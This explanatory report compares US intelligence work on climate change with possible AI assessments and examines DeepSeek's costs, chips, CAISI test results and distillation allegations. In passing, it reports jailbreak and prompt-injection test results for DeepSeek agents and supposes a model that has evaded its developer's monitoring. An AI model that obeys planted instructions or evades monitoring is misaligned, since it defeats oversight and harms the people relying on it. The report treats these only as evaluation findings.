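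Fingar gave the assessment "low to moderate" confidence and blamed a "cascade of uncertainties". The climate projections might be wrong, and so might the estimates of local effects and of each country's ability to cope. If each of the three had, for example, an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, all three would be right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

### Objections at the hearing

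Darrell Issa, a Republican, called the project a "dangerous diversion" at a time when the agencies were short of analysts to look for terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. He added that the CIA had no climatologists and should not employ any. James Sensenbrenner, another Republican, asked what would happen to the assessment if the IPCC's projections were wrong, and Fingar replied, "If that is wrong, then what follows is wrong."

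Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, said Congress had asked the wrong agencies. Fingar agreed that the assessment contained no secretly collected information, and had told the hearing earlier, "We can't steal Mother Nature's intentions." He argued that the agencies had contributed analysts who knew how to work out security consequences, and that it did not matter where their information came from.

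Hoekstra then asked whether anyone had tried to find out how foreign governments were planning for a warmer world, and nobody had. This was his best argument, because spies are better placed to learn about a government's private plans than about any other part of the problem.

Some Democrats suspected political interference of a different kind. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, pointed to a sentence in Fingar's statement which suggested that efforts to deal with climate change might affect US security more than climate change itself. Markey had read the classified assessment and said this idea was not in it. He accused the Bush White House of adding the sentence. Fingar replied that the White House's only involvement was the budget office's normal review, and that the office had not asked for changes to that part.

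The agencies had classified the full assessment as Confidential, the lowest level. Fingar explained that the United States would find it harder to work with other governments if it publicly named the ones it thought too incompetent to cope. Neither party accepted this. *Sparks Fly at Joint Hearing on National Intelligence Assessment* (Weisshaar, 2008) reported that Democrats wanted the text released so that agencies and businesses could prepare, while Republicans wanted to show how little the analysts had added.

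### A CIA centre and a blocked statement

In 2009 the CIA, under director Leon Panetta, opened a Center on Climate Change and National Security. Republicans in Congress tried to block its funding. The center also lost possible support outside government in 2011, when the CIA refused a request for its studies, saying every passage was secret. Steven Aftergood, who campaigned against unnecessary secrecy, wrote in *At CIA, Climate Change Is a Secret* (Secrecy News, 2011) that nobody could expect useful work on climate from an office with that attitude.

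The CIA closed the centre in 2012, after Panetta left. A spokesman told AFP that a team in a new office for economic and energy matters would continue the work with essentially the same resources (*CIA closes dedicated climate change unit*, 2012). Republican hostility may have contributed to the closure, but SEJ's *Amid Budget Scrutiny, CIA Shutters Climate Center* notes that the intelligence budget was also shrinking. Obama, who wanted more action on climate change, was president when the centre closed and when MEDEA ended.

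Political interference was much more obvious in 2019. Rod Schoonover, a former chemistry professor in the State Department's intelligence bureau, prepared a written statement for a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 5 June. Its main conclusion was that climate change would have "wide-ranging implications" for US national security over the next 20 years. Fingar had told Congress the same thing in almost the same words under an earlier Republican president.

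White House staff wrote comments in the margins of the draft, which survives as *The National Security Implications of Climate Change* (Schoonover, 2019). Eos' *Trump administration suppressed science climate analyst charges* quotes several, including "junk science" and "climate alarm propaganda". One comment was that a consensus of peer-reviewed literature "has nothing to do with truth". According to *Schiff Demands Intelligence Agencies Provide Documents On White House's Suppression* (Eilperin and Dennis, 2019), officials tried to cut more than a third of the text, and when the State Department refused, they kept all of it out of the record. Schoonover was still able to speak at the hearing, and he resigned in July.

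Much of the dispute was about pages that summarised outside scientists' findings. Axios' *White House blocks testimony on climate change for not following administration's views* (2019) cites a New York Times report that the final reason for blocking the statement was its five pages of science. Relying on outside findings had let analysts write about climate change without becoming climatologists, but it could not protect them from officials who rejected those findings.

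### The 2021 estimate

President Biden ordered the first national intelligence estimate on climate change, the National Intelligence Council's *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security*, which ODNI published in October 2021. The division of work was the same as in 2008, but more formal. Congress had created a Climate Security Advisory Council that brought together intelligence agencies and scientific agencies such as NASA, and the scientific agencies reviewed the estimate's science.

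| | 2008 assessment | 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical projections | IPCC, with commissioned studies of about 60 countries | IPCC, the US National Climate Assessment and federal science agencies |
| Time horizon | 2030 | 2040 |
| Effects inside the United States | Covered | Excluded |
| Places of most concern | Sub-Saharan Africa; poor states in the Middle East and in Central and Southeast Asia | Afghanistan, Burma, Colombia, Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, India, Iraq, Nicaragua, North Korea and Pakistan; Central Africa and small Pacific islands |
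| Confidence in the science | No separate level in the public statement | High for global temperature, moderate for regional extremes |
| Confidence in the security judgements | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Publication | Classified, with a public statement | Public |

The estimate had three key judgements. Countries would probably argue more about who should cut emissions and who should pay, and would compete over clean-energy technology and minerals. The physical effects of climate change would probably worsen disputes between countries, particularly in the Arctic and, after 2030, over water and migration. The effects would be most severe in developing countries, where they would make instability and possibly internal conflict more likely.

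These judgements answered part of Hoekstra's complaint, because many of them were about what governments intended to do in response to climate change. The analysts judged, for example, that some countries were using climate pledges to hide a lack of seriousness. They also saw a growing risk that a country would try, on its own and perhaps secretly, to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere.

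The council also listed events that would change its judgements, such as a breakthrough in nuclear fusion or signs that a major ocean current was close to collapse. Readers could therefore tell when the estimate was out of date. However, Just Security's *Getting climate intelligence right* criticised the council for leaving its warning of "massive" effects on the United States until the last paragraph. It also argued that the analysts had overlooked how people increase their own vulnerability, for instance by moving to coasts.

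Climate models had improved greatly since 2008, but the agencies were no more confident in their security judgements. They attributed this to the complexity of human and state decisions and the difficulty of connecting climate models to political ones.

### Climate leaves the annual report

The annual threat assessment of March 2025 was the first in more than a decade to omit climate change, according to *2025 Annual Threat Assessment First in Over A Decade to Omit Climate* (Sikorsky, 2025). Senator Angus King asked Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, whether the problem had been solved. She denied that anyone had left climate change out deliberately, according to NewsNation's *Gabbard pressed on omission of climate change from threat report* (2025). But she also said she had ordered a focus on the "most extreme and critical direct threats", according to the Tampa Free Press. An instruction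 like that can exclude a slow, indirect hazard without mentioning it.

The omission also made the assessment of Russia less informative. Sikorsky notes that a passage on Russia in the Arctic did not mention melting ice. In 2021 the agencies had judged that the loss of ice was already increasing competition there, so readers in 2025 were told about the competition but not about one of its main causes.

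The lack of expertise was the easiest of the 2008 objections to address, because scientists elsewhere in government could review the work. It is still unclear how much other intelligence work the 2008 assessment displaced. It used analysts' time but no secret collection, and nobody has published figures on what those analysts would otherwise have done. The political dispute was never settled, and the agencies' public treatment of the subject changed with the administration.

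### How AI differs

Climate analysts could draw on a mature science. Researchers produced the first computer simulations of warming from carbon dioxide in 1967, and by 2021 more than 30 centres worldwide were making long-range projections. Climate researchers test a model by starting it several decades in the past and comparing its results with what happened. AI researchers can predict fairly well how more computing power will improve a model's accuracy at predicting text, but not what the model will then be able to do or whether it will stay within its operators' limits.

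The 2021 analysts openly set aside "small minority" views, including denial of climate change and the belief that it was a near-term threat to human existence. An AI estimate could not set aside such views as easily, because leading researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction.

AI also lacks an equivalent of the IPCC. The nearest counterparts are the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a scientific panel that the United Nations set up in 2025. Bengio's report reviews the evidence on what AI can do and what could go wrong, which would give analysts a useful starting point. But it does not provide a central projection accepted by the US government, as the IPCC did for Fingar's team.

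The speed of AI development makes this harder. The 2008 assessment took about two years from the first review to the hearing, and the IPCC publishes a full report roughly every seven years. An AI assessment written on either timetable would describe models that developers had already replaced. The climate expected in 2030 was also largely fixed by 2008, but AI in 2030 depends on research and investment that have not happened yet.

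The biggest practical difference between climate change and frontier AI may be who owns the data. Climate scientists publish most of their measurements, and the secret satellite images that MEDEA wanted belonged to the government, so Clinton could order their release. To study frontier models, intelligence agencies would have to ask companies for access. CAISI or another testing body might get that access more easily.

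The agencies' practice of avoiding domestic subjects also matters more for AI than for climate change. In 2021 the analysts could leave out effects inside the United States because federal science agencies studied them. An AI estimate with the same limit would exclude the companies that build many of the most capable models.

The case for intelligence work is stronger on AI than it was on climate because the United States has a rival in AI. Hoekstra's complaint that the agencies had added nothing secret would be much weaker against an assessment of Chinese AI, because secret collection might reveal what China was hiding. But rivalry makes it harder to pool evidence. Russia could share old measurements of the Arctic Ocean at little risk, while a Chinese or American developer that shared details of a failed safety test might reveal how its model worked.

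### Lessons for an AI assessment

Of the methods used in the climate assessments, the division of work applies best to AI. Technical experts could judge what a model can do and how often it exceeds its limits, and intelligence analysts could judge how governments, criminals and armed forces would respond. An AI estimate should also give separate confidence levels, as the 2021 climate estimate did, because a single level would hide differences between judgments. Testers might have high confidence that a model can break into a certain kind of network, while analysts have low confidence about who will use it and when.

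Issa suggested another useful limit in 2008. Congress would give the agencies a hypothetical change in climate and ask how it would affect American security. Fingar agreed. Analysts could do the same for AI without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. For example, they could ask whether the Chinese government would warn anyone if one of its developers lost control of a model, or whether it would blame the United States.

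The climate precedent gives less support for a joint estimate of how likely people are to lose control of AI. The agencies never produced their own forecast of global temperature and could rely on a scientific consensus. On AI, they would have to choose between competing technical views or present several baselines and show how the security judgements changed with each.

An AI estimate would probably also be fragile. One president ordered the climate estimate, and less than four years later one Director's decision about scope was enough to keep climate change out of the annual report. Political pressure could keep AI out too. Congress could make that harder by requiring regular estimates on AI by name, much as the fiscal 2026 act required a single estimate on Chinese biotechnology.

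## How well did anyone judge Chinese AI after DeepSeek?

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised investors and politicians with a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at very low cost. Investors misjudged the cost, even though most of the information they needed was already public. Government testers later measured the abilities of DeepSeek's models fairly well. Outsiders still disagree about how many chips the company has, and almost everything US intelligence agencies thought at the time remains secret.

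### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022. DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, on 26 December 2024, and R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025. It published both models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone with enough hardware could run and test the models. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did about as well as models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released earlier in 2024. R1 roughly matched o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months before.

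Attentive readers had some warning. DeepSeek had started a price war among Chinese developers in May 2024 and had shown an early version of R1 in November. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) recounts an interview in which DeepSeek's chief executive had said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) disclosed that the company had used a model from the R1 series to help train V3, and it contained the cost figure that alarmed investors a month later.

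Technology shares fell on 27 January because the low figure suggested that other AI companies were overvalued, according to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*. Nvidia alone lost almost $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. According to Just Security, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

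### Does the $5.6 million figure add up?

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with every chip running. Anyone can check the claim in four steps:

1. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 2.788 million chip-hours cost $5.576 million.
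2. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
3. There are about 10 billion seconds in 2.788 million hours, so each chip had to perform about 330 trillion operations a second.
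4. The chip's peak speed is about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and about twice that in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. The chips therefore had to run at between 17 and 33 per cent of their peak.

That is an ordinary rate. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses for comparison, on about 15.6 trillion tokens in 30.84 million H100 chip-hours. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, and the same calculation gives about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, almost exactly DeepSeek's rate. DeepSeek needed about an eleventh of the hours mainly because V3 uses about an eleventh as many parameters per token. If DeepSeek had claimed only a tenth of the hours it did, its chips would have had to exceed their peak speed.

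Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general rules about model size and training data to estimate that V3 should have needed about 2.5 million chip-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million for gpt-oss, a smaller open model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

This arithmetic shows that the claim is plausible but can't prove it. Anyone can count the parameters in the published model, but outsiders have only DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens. If the company had used twice as many tokens, the true number of hours would be roughly double.

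The larger problem was that people misunderstood what the figure covered. DeepSeek stated that it included only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out most salaries, failed attempts before the final run, and data gathering. The hourly price covers a share of the hardware's cost for 57 days, but buying 2,048 such chips would have cost about $61 million, assuming $30,000 each.

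Investors who treated $5.6 million as the cost of matching DeepSeek were therefore comparing one training run with other companies' whole budgets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that a comparable Anthropic model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs. Amodei runs a competitor and favours export controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement, but the calculation above supports his point about scale.

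### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

The cost of one training run is a poor guide to how many chips a company has. That number matters for policy because a developer with 50,000 chips can run many more experiments than one with 2,000, and because some of the chips may have reached China illegally.

Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said in January 2025 he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. A week later SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, also estimated about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation but thought most were versions Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The House select committee on China published its own report in April. In September 2025 DeepSeek gave new figures for R1 in the journal *Nature*.

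| Source | What the figure covers | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 report, December 2024 | Chips and cost for V3's final training | 2,048 H800s; $5.576 million | Company's own account |
| Wang, January 2025 | Total stock | About 50,000 H100s | "Understanding"; no method given |
| SemiAnalysis, January 2025 | Total stock and spending | About 50,000, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s; about $1.6 billion on servers | Industry contacts and cost modelling |
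| House China committee, April 2025 | Total stock | About 60,000 Nvidia chips | Outside reporting, including SemiAnalysis |
| DeepSeek in *Nature*, September 2025 | Extra training that turned V3 into R1 | 512 H800s; $294,000 | Company's own account, peer reviewed |

The lowest and highest figures don't contradict each other, because a company can own 60,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one model. The committee's total also equals High-Flyer's 10,000 older chips plus SemiAnalysis's 50,000, so it can't be treated as independent confirmation.

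The main disagreement is about the H100s. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of them and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get around export controls. The official gave no number or evidence. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek said in *Nature* that it also owned older A100 chips and had used them for early experiments, but High-Flyer had bought A100s while that was still legal, so this does not settle the disagreement.

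If the official was drawing on intelligence, this is the kind of question where intelligence could add the most. Purchase orders, shipping records and messages between middlemen could show what DeepSeek bought, which testing its models could not.

### What did government testers find?

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has been evaluating Chinese models since 2025. It published its first results on 30 September that year, eight months after R1's release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber security tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

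The testers found larger differences in security. When they used a common trick to get round the models' refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the evaluation proof that "American AI dominates". That was a political reading, and the comparison was partly unfair to R1, because CAISI tested it against GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months after R1. But the detailed scores, which CAISI reprinted in December 2025 with results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, are informative. R1 answered 87.5 per cent of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test, close to GPT-5's 89.8 per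 cent. It solved only 16.7 per cent of a set of hacking challenges, against GPT-5's 73.5 per cent. Someone who judged R1 by asking it questions would have thought it much closer to the frontier than someone who gave it a long practical task.

The same pattern appears in CAISI's later work. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results made V4 look about as good as two-month-old American models. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some whose questions were not public, so developers could not have trained on them. V4's results on those benchmarks were among its worst.

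CAISI estimates overall ability by giving each AI model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, then predicting success from the difference between them. This method can compare models even if they attempted different tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 scored 800. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance.

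CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found in July that this model, from another Chinese developer, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The same month, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI reported on Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested it on a simulated company network where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

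| Chinese model | Test | Its score | Best US score in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 16.7% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | Exploiting browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
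| Kimi K3 | Attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 of 32 on average | Step 28.5 of 32 on average |

There are good reasons to trust these measurements despite the politics around them. CAISI reproduced some of the developers' own results to check its setup of the models. For GLM-5.2, it used a mathematics prompt from the developer that raised the scores. It has also published findings unfavorable to American companies. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but by May 2026 DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack in CAISI's tests, so the earlier results on DeepSeek's security no longer describe Chinese models in general.

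CAISI could do most of this because Chinese developers publish their weights. It downloaded DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and ran them on its own servers. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights when the British and American testers examined it, and they ran only a few cyber tests. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, public testing would be much less informative, and secret collection would matter more.

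### How far behind is China now?

Most careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models about four to eight months behind the best publicly released American ones. In May, CAISI estimated that V4 was eight months behind. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, six months after the American model it matched overall and four months after the one it matched on cyber tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was six months behind and put the minimum at four.

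Some analysts think China is much closer. After K3's release, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had "caught up". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him and notes that K3 trailed only the two newest American models in one independent ranking. Bloomberg's research arm put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent.

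A gap in percentage points depends heavily on which tests go into the average. V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, largely because both models solved nearly every problem, but the difference on PortBench was 34 points. If most of the tests in an average are ones that every leading model passes, the gap will be small even when one model is far better at difficult work.

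The gap may also have started to widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightened controls on chips and distillation. The best-supported estimate of the gap in mid-2026 is about six months, but it covers only released models.

### How much does distillation explain?

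In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting abilities from American models since at least late 2024.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the methods in the advisory. The companies allegedly opened large numbers of fraudulent accounts, bought access through grey-market resellers and routed requests to hide their origin. DeepSeek allegedly prompted models to write out reasoning that their developers wanted to keep hidden, because worked reasoning teaches a student model how to solve a problem as well as the answer. MiniMax allegedly switched its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

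American companies had already made similar accusations. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers had noticed people apparently linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In an April memo on the matter, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last, according to Axios.

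The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the September allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A year earlier, DeepSeek had said in *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it used contained some text that OpenAI's models had written.

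The companies' records of accounts and requests are strong evidence that large-scale distillation took place, but how much it contributed is harder to show. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In July talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft.

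The advisory links DeepSeek's campaign to the training of V3 and R1, but many of the American models it lists as targets, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1. Outputs from those models could have improved later versions of V3 and R1, but not the R1 released in January 2025. Only the older models on the list, such as versions of GPT-4, could have contributed to the original releases.

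The agencies also called the $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it left out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. They were right that the figure was incomplete, but the data may not have cost much. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted had produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, the three companies together would have paid about $480,000 at list prices. American companies had spent far more developing the models, and DeepSeek never had to pay that cost.

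V3's training record suggests that distillation could have helped most in post-training, the stage at which a model learns from worked answers. DeepSeek spent only 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours on this stage. Good examples from a stronger model can greatly improve a model there with little computing. But such examples would not replace the 2.66 million chip-hours DeepSeek spent training the base model, or the design that let V3 use so few parameters at a time. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

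If Chinese progress slows once American companies block distillation, the cause will be hard to identify, because the United States also announced tighter chip restrictions in November 2026. Each side of the dispute could then attribute the widening gap to the cause it already favoured.

### Who misjudged what?

Policymakers and investors underestimated Chinese capability before January 2025, and some then overcorrected. R1 was close to the American frontier in mathematics and general knowledge, but CAISI later found it weak at practical software and hacking tasks. Specialists who read DeepSeek's papers had less reason to be surprised.

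The clearest error was about cost, and most of the blame belongs to the investors and commentators who mistook the cost of training for the full cost of development. DeepSeek benefited from the confusion, but it had published the figure and its exclusions in the same document, so an analyst could have found both before the shares fell.

It is still too early to say who was wrong about chips. The published totals are based on a few overlapping private estimates, and no US agency has released its own count.

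The evidence on intent is weaker still. The agencies wrote in the September advisory that the distillation campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they were using the intelligence community's probability scale, "likely" means a 55 to 80 per cent chance. Knowing about the campaigns is also much less than directing them, and SecureWorld points out that the advisory contains no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated them. The official who spoke to Reuters in June 2025 went further, saying that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, but published no evidence that outsiders could check.

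None of this shows how well the intelligence agencies did. The advisory dates the distillation to late 2024, but the agencies could have learned about it much later from American companies. Sacks did not say whether his "substantial evidence" came from the agencies or from OpenAI. Six months after R1's release, the AI Action Plan told the government to prioritise intelligence on foreign frontier projects, which suggests the White House was dissatisfied with what it had been getting.

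Even that is ambiguous, since policymakers can be surprised because analysts missed something or because nobody senior read their warning. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to see what the agencies wrote about DeepSeek before 20 January 2025, and no such document is public.

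## What does secret collection add to open sources?

Secret collection adds little to what anyone can learn by testing a released AI model. It adds most on what developers and governments hide, such as smuggled chips, unreleased models and accidents. Intelligence agencies also analyze public or commercially available information, which is called open-source intelligence, so they often need to decide whether a question justifies secret collection.

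Besides spying, there is cleared access, in which a company shows private records to officials or outside experts who agree to protect them.

| Question | What open sources can show | What only secret collection or cleared access could show |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of a released model | Benchmark scores and direct tests | Results the developer withheld, and records of real use |
| Training compute | Figures in papers; rough totals from satellite images and power supplies | Which chips trained which model, and for how long |
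| Chip smuggling | Odd patterns in customs records, shell companies, court cases | Orders, middlemen's messages and the final user |
| Unreleased models | Hints from staff, and voluntary disclosures | Test results, training logs and release plans |
| Leaders' intentions | Speeches, plans, laws and budgets | Private orders, doubts and disagreements |
| Security of model weights | Company policies and disclosed breaches | Thieves' plans, undisclosed thefts and untested weaknesses |
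| Loss-of-control behaviour | Tests of public models and published incident reports | Internal logs and incidents the developer concealed |

Even for released models, public tests are better at showing how fast AI is improving than how good it is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task would take a human expert. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in those human times. The estimated rate of progress changed by less than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error could make each model's task length 2.3 times too long or too short. A model rated at 16 hours might manage tasks of anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

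Benchmarks can also give a poor picture of ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from public scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the public estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so the two kinds of figure don't measure quite the same thing. Records of how staff use a model would help an analyst judge how well it does ordinary work, but an official's intercepted message repeating a benchmark score would not.

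Open sources already show leaders' broad aims. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that China's 2017 AI plan set a target of becoming the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. US agencies' 2025 judgement that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to lead by that date therefore added little to what China had announced. Secret collection would be more useful for learning what Chinese leaders would give up to reach the target, or whether they would tell anyone about a serious accident.

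Secret collection can miss a loss of control that the developer hasn't noticed, because there may be no message or document for a spy to find. If the developer knows that its model has evaded monitoring, an agency might intercept engineers discussing it.

### Estimating a data centre's computing capacity

Suppose satellite images and power company filings show that a new AI campus has a power supply of 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives this as the size of campuses due for completion in 2026, such as OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. An analyst has to make several assumptions to estimate how large a model the campus could train. The values below are illustrative and assume recent Nvidia chips of the GB200 type.

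| Step | Assumed value | Plausible range | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the power supply in use | 80% | 60–100% | 800 megawatts |
| Share that reaches the computers, not the cooling | 80% | 70–90% | 640 megawatts |
| Power per chip, including its share of other equipment | 2 kilowatts | 1.7–2.3 kilowatts | 320,000 chips |
| Peak speed per chip | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second | Known, if the chip is known | 8 × 10²⁰ a second |
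| Share of peak speed achieved in training | 35% | 25–45% | 2.8 × 10²⁰ a second |
| Share of chip time spent on one model over 100 days | 50% | 20–100% | 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations in total |

If the errors in the first three steps all pushed the estimate in the same direction, the campus could have as few as 180,000 chips or as many as 530,000. Independent errors partly cancel, so a more reasonable range is about 230,000 to 450,000. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a large developer from a small one without secret collection.

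Identifying the type of chip matters more than counting the chips. The older H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the campus used H100s, the same power would run about 457,000 chips but deliver 43 per cent less computing.

The estimate for a single model is much less certain. The combined errors from all the steps mean the true figure could be about 2.5 times higher or lower, a range of 0.5 to 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Most of this uncertainty comes from the last step, because a satellite can't show whether chips are training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. An informant who knew how the company divided its chip time could reduce the error from a factor of 2.5 to about 1.5.

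Even a perfect figure for computing would not settle how good the model was, because the developer's methods matter too, as DeepSeek's V3 showed.

### What one company's disclosure made possible

Outsiders usually know least about unreleased models, but a developer can change that by publishing a few numbers, as OpenAI's chief scientist did on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

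The data concern pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers measure how well it does this. They give the model some text, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each correct next token, and average the results to get the loss, or log-perplexity. A correct token scores 0.69 if the model gave it a 50 per cent chance and 0.51 if the model gave it a 60 per cent chance, so a lower loss means better predictions.

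OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code. METR's analysis appeared two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). METR fitted two straight lines to the points, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The typical probability a model gave to the correct token therefore rose by about 2 per cent a year before the break and about 17 per cent a year afterwards. The exact ratio depends on how the lines are drawn, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to the Swedish technology site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

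No public benchmark had shown this change. Techkoll reports that neither METR's capability index nor that of the research group Epoch AI has a matching break. One likely reason is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of the acceleration in loss could therefore be real even if AI was not gaining useful abilities seven times faster.

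The data have other weaknesses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the code sample was small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens partway through the series, which may affect the comparison. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement but does not rule it out. OpenAI also did not say how much computing power each model used, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more computing power.

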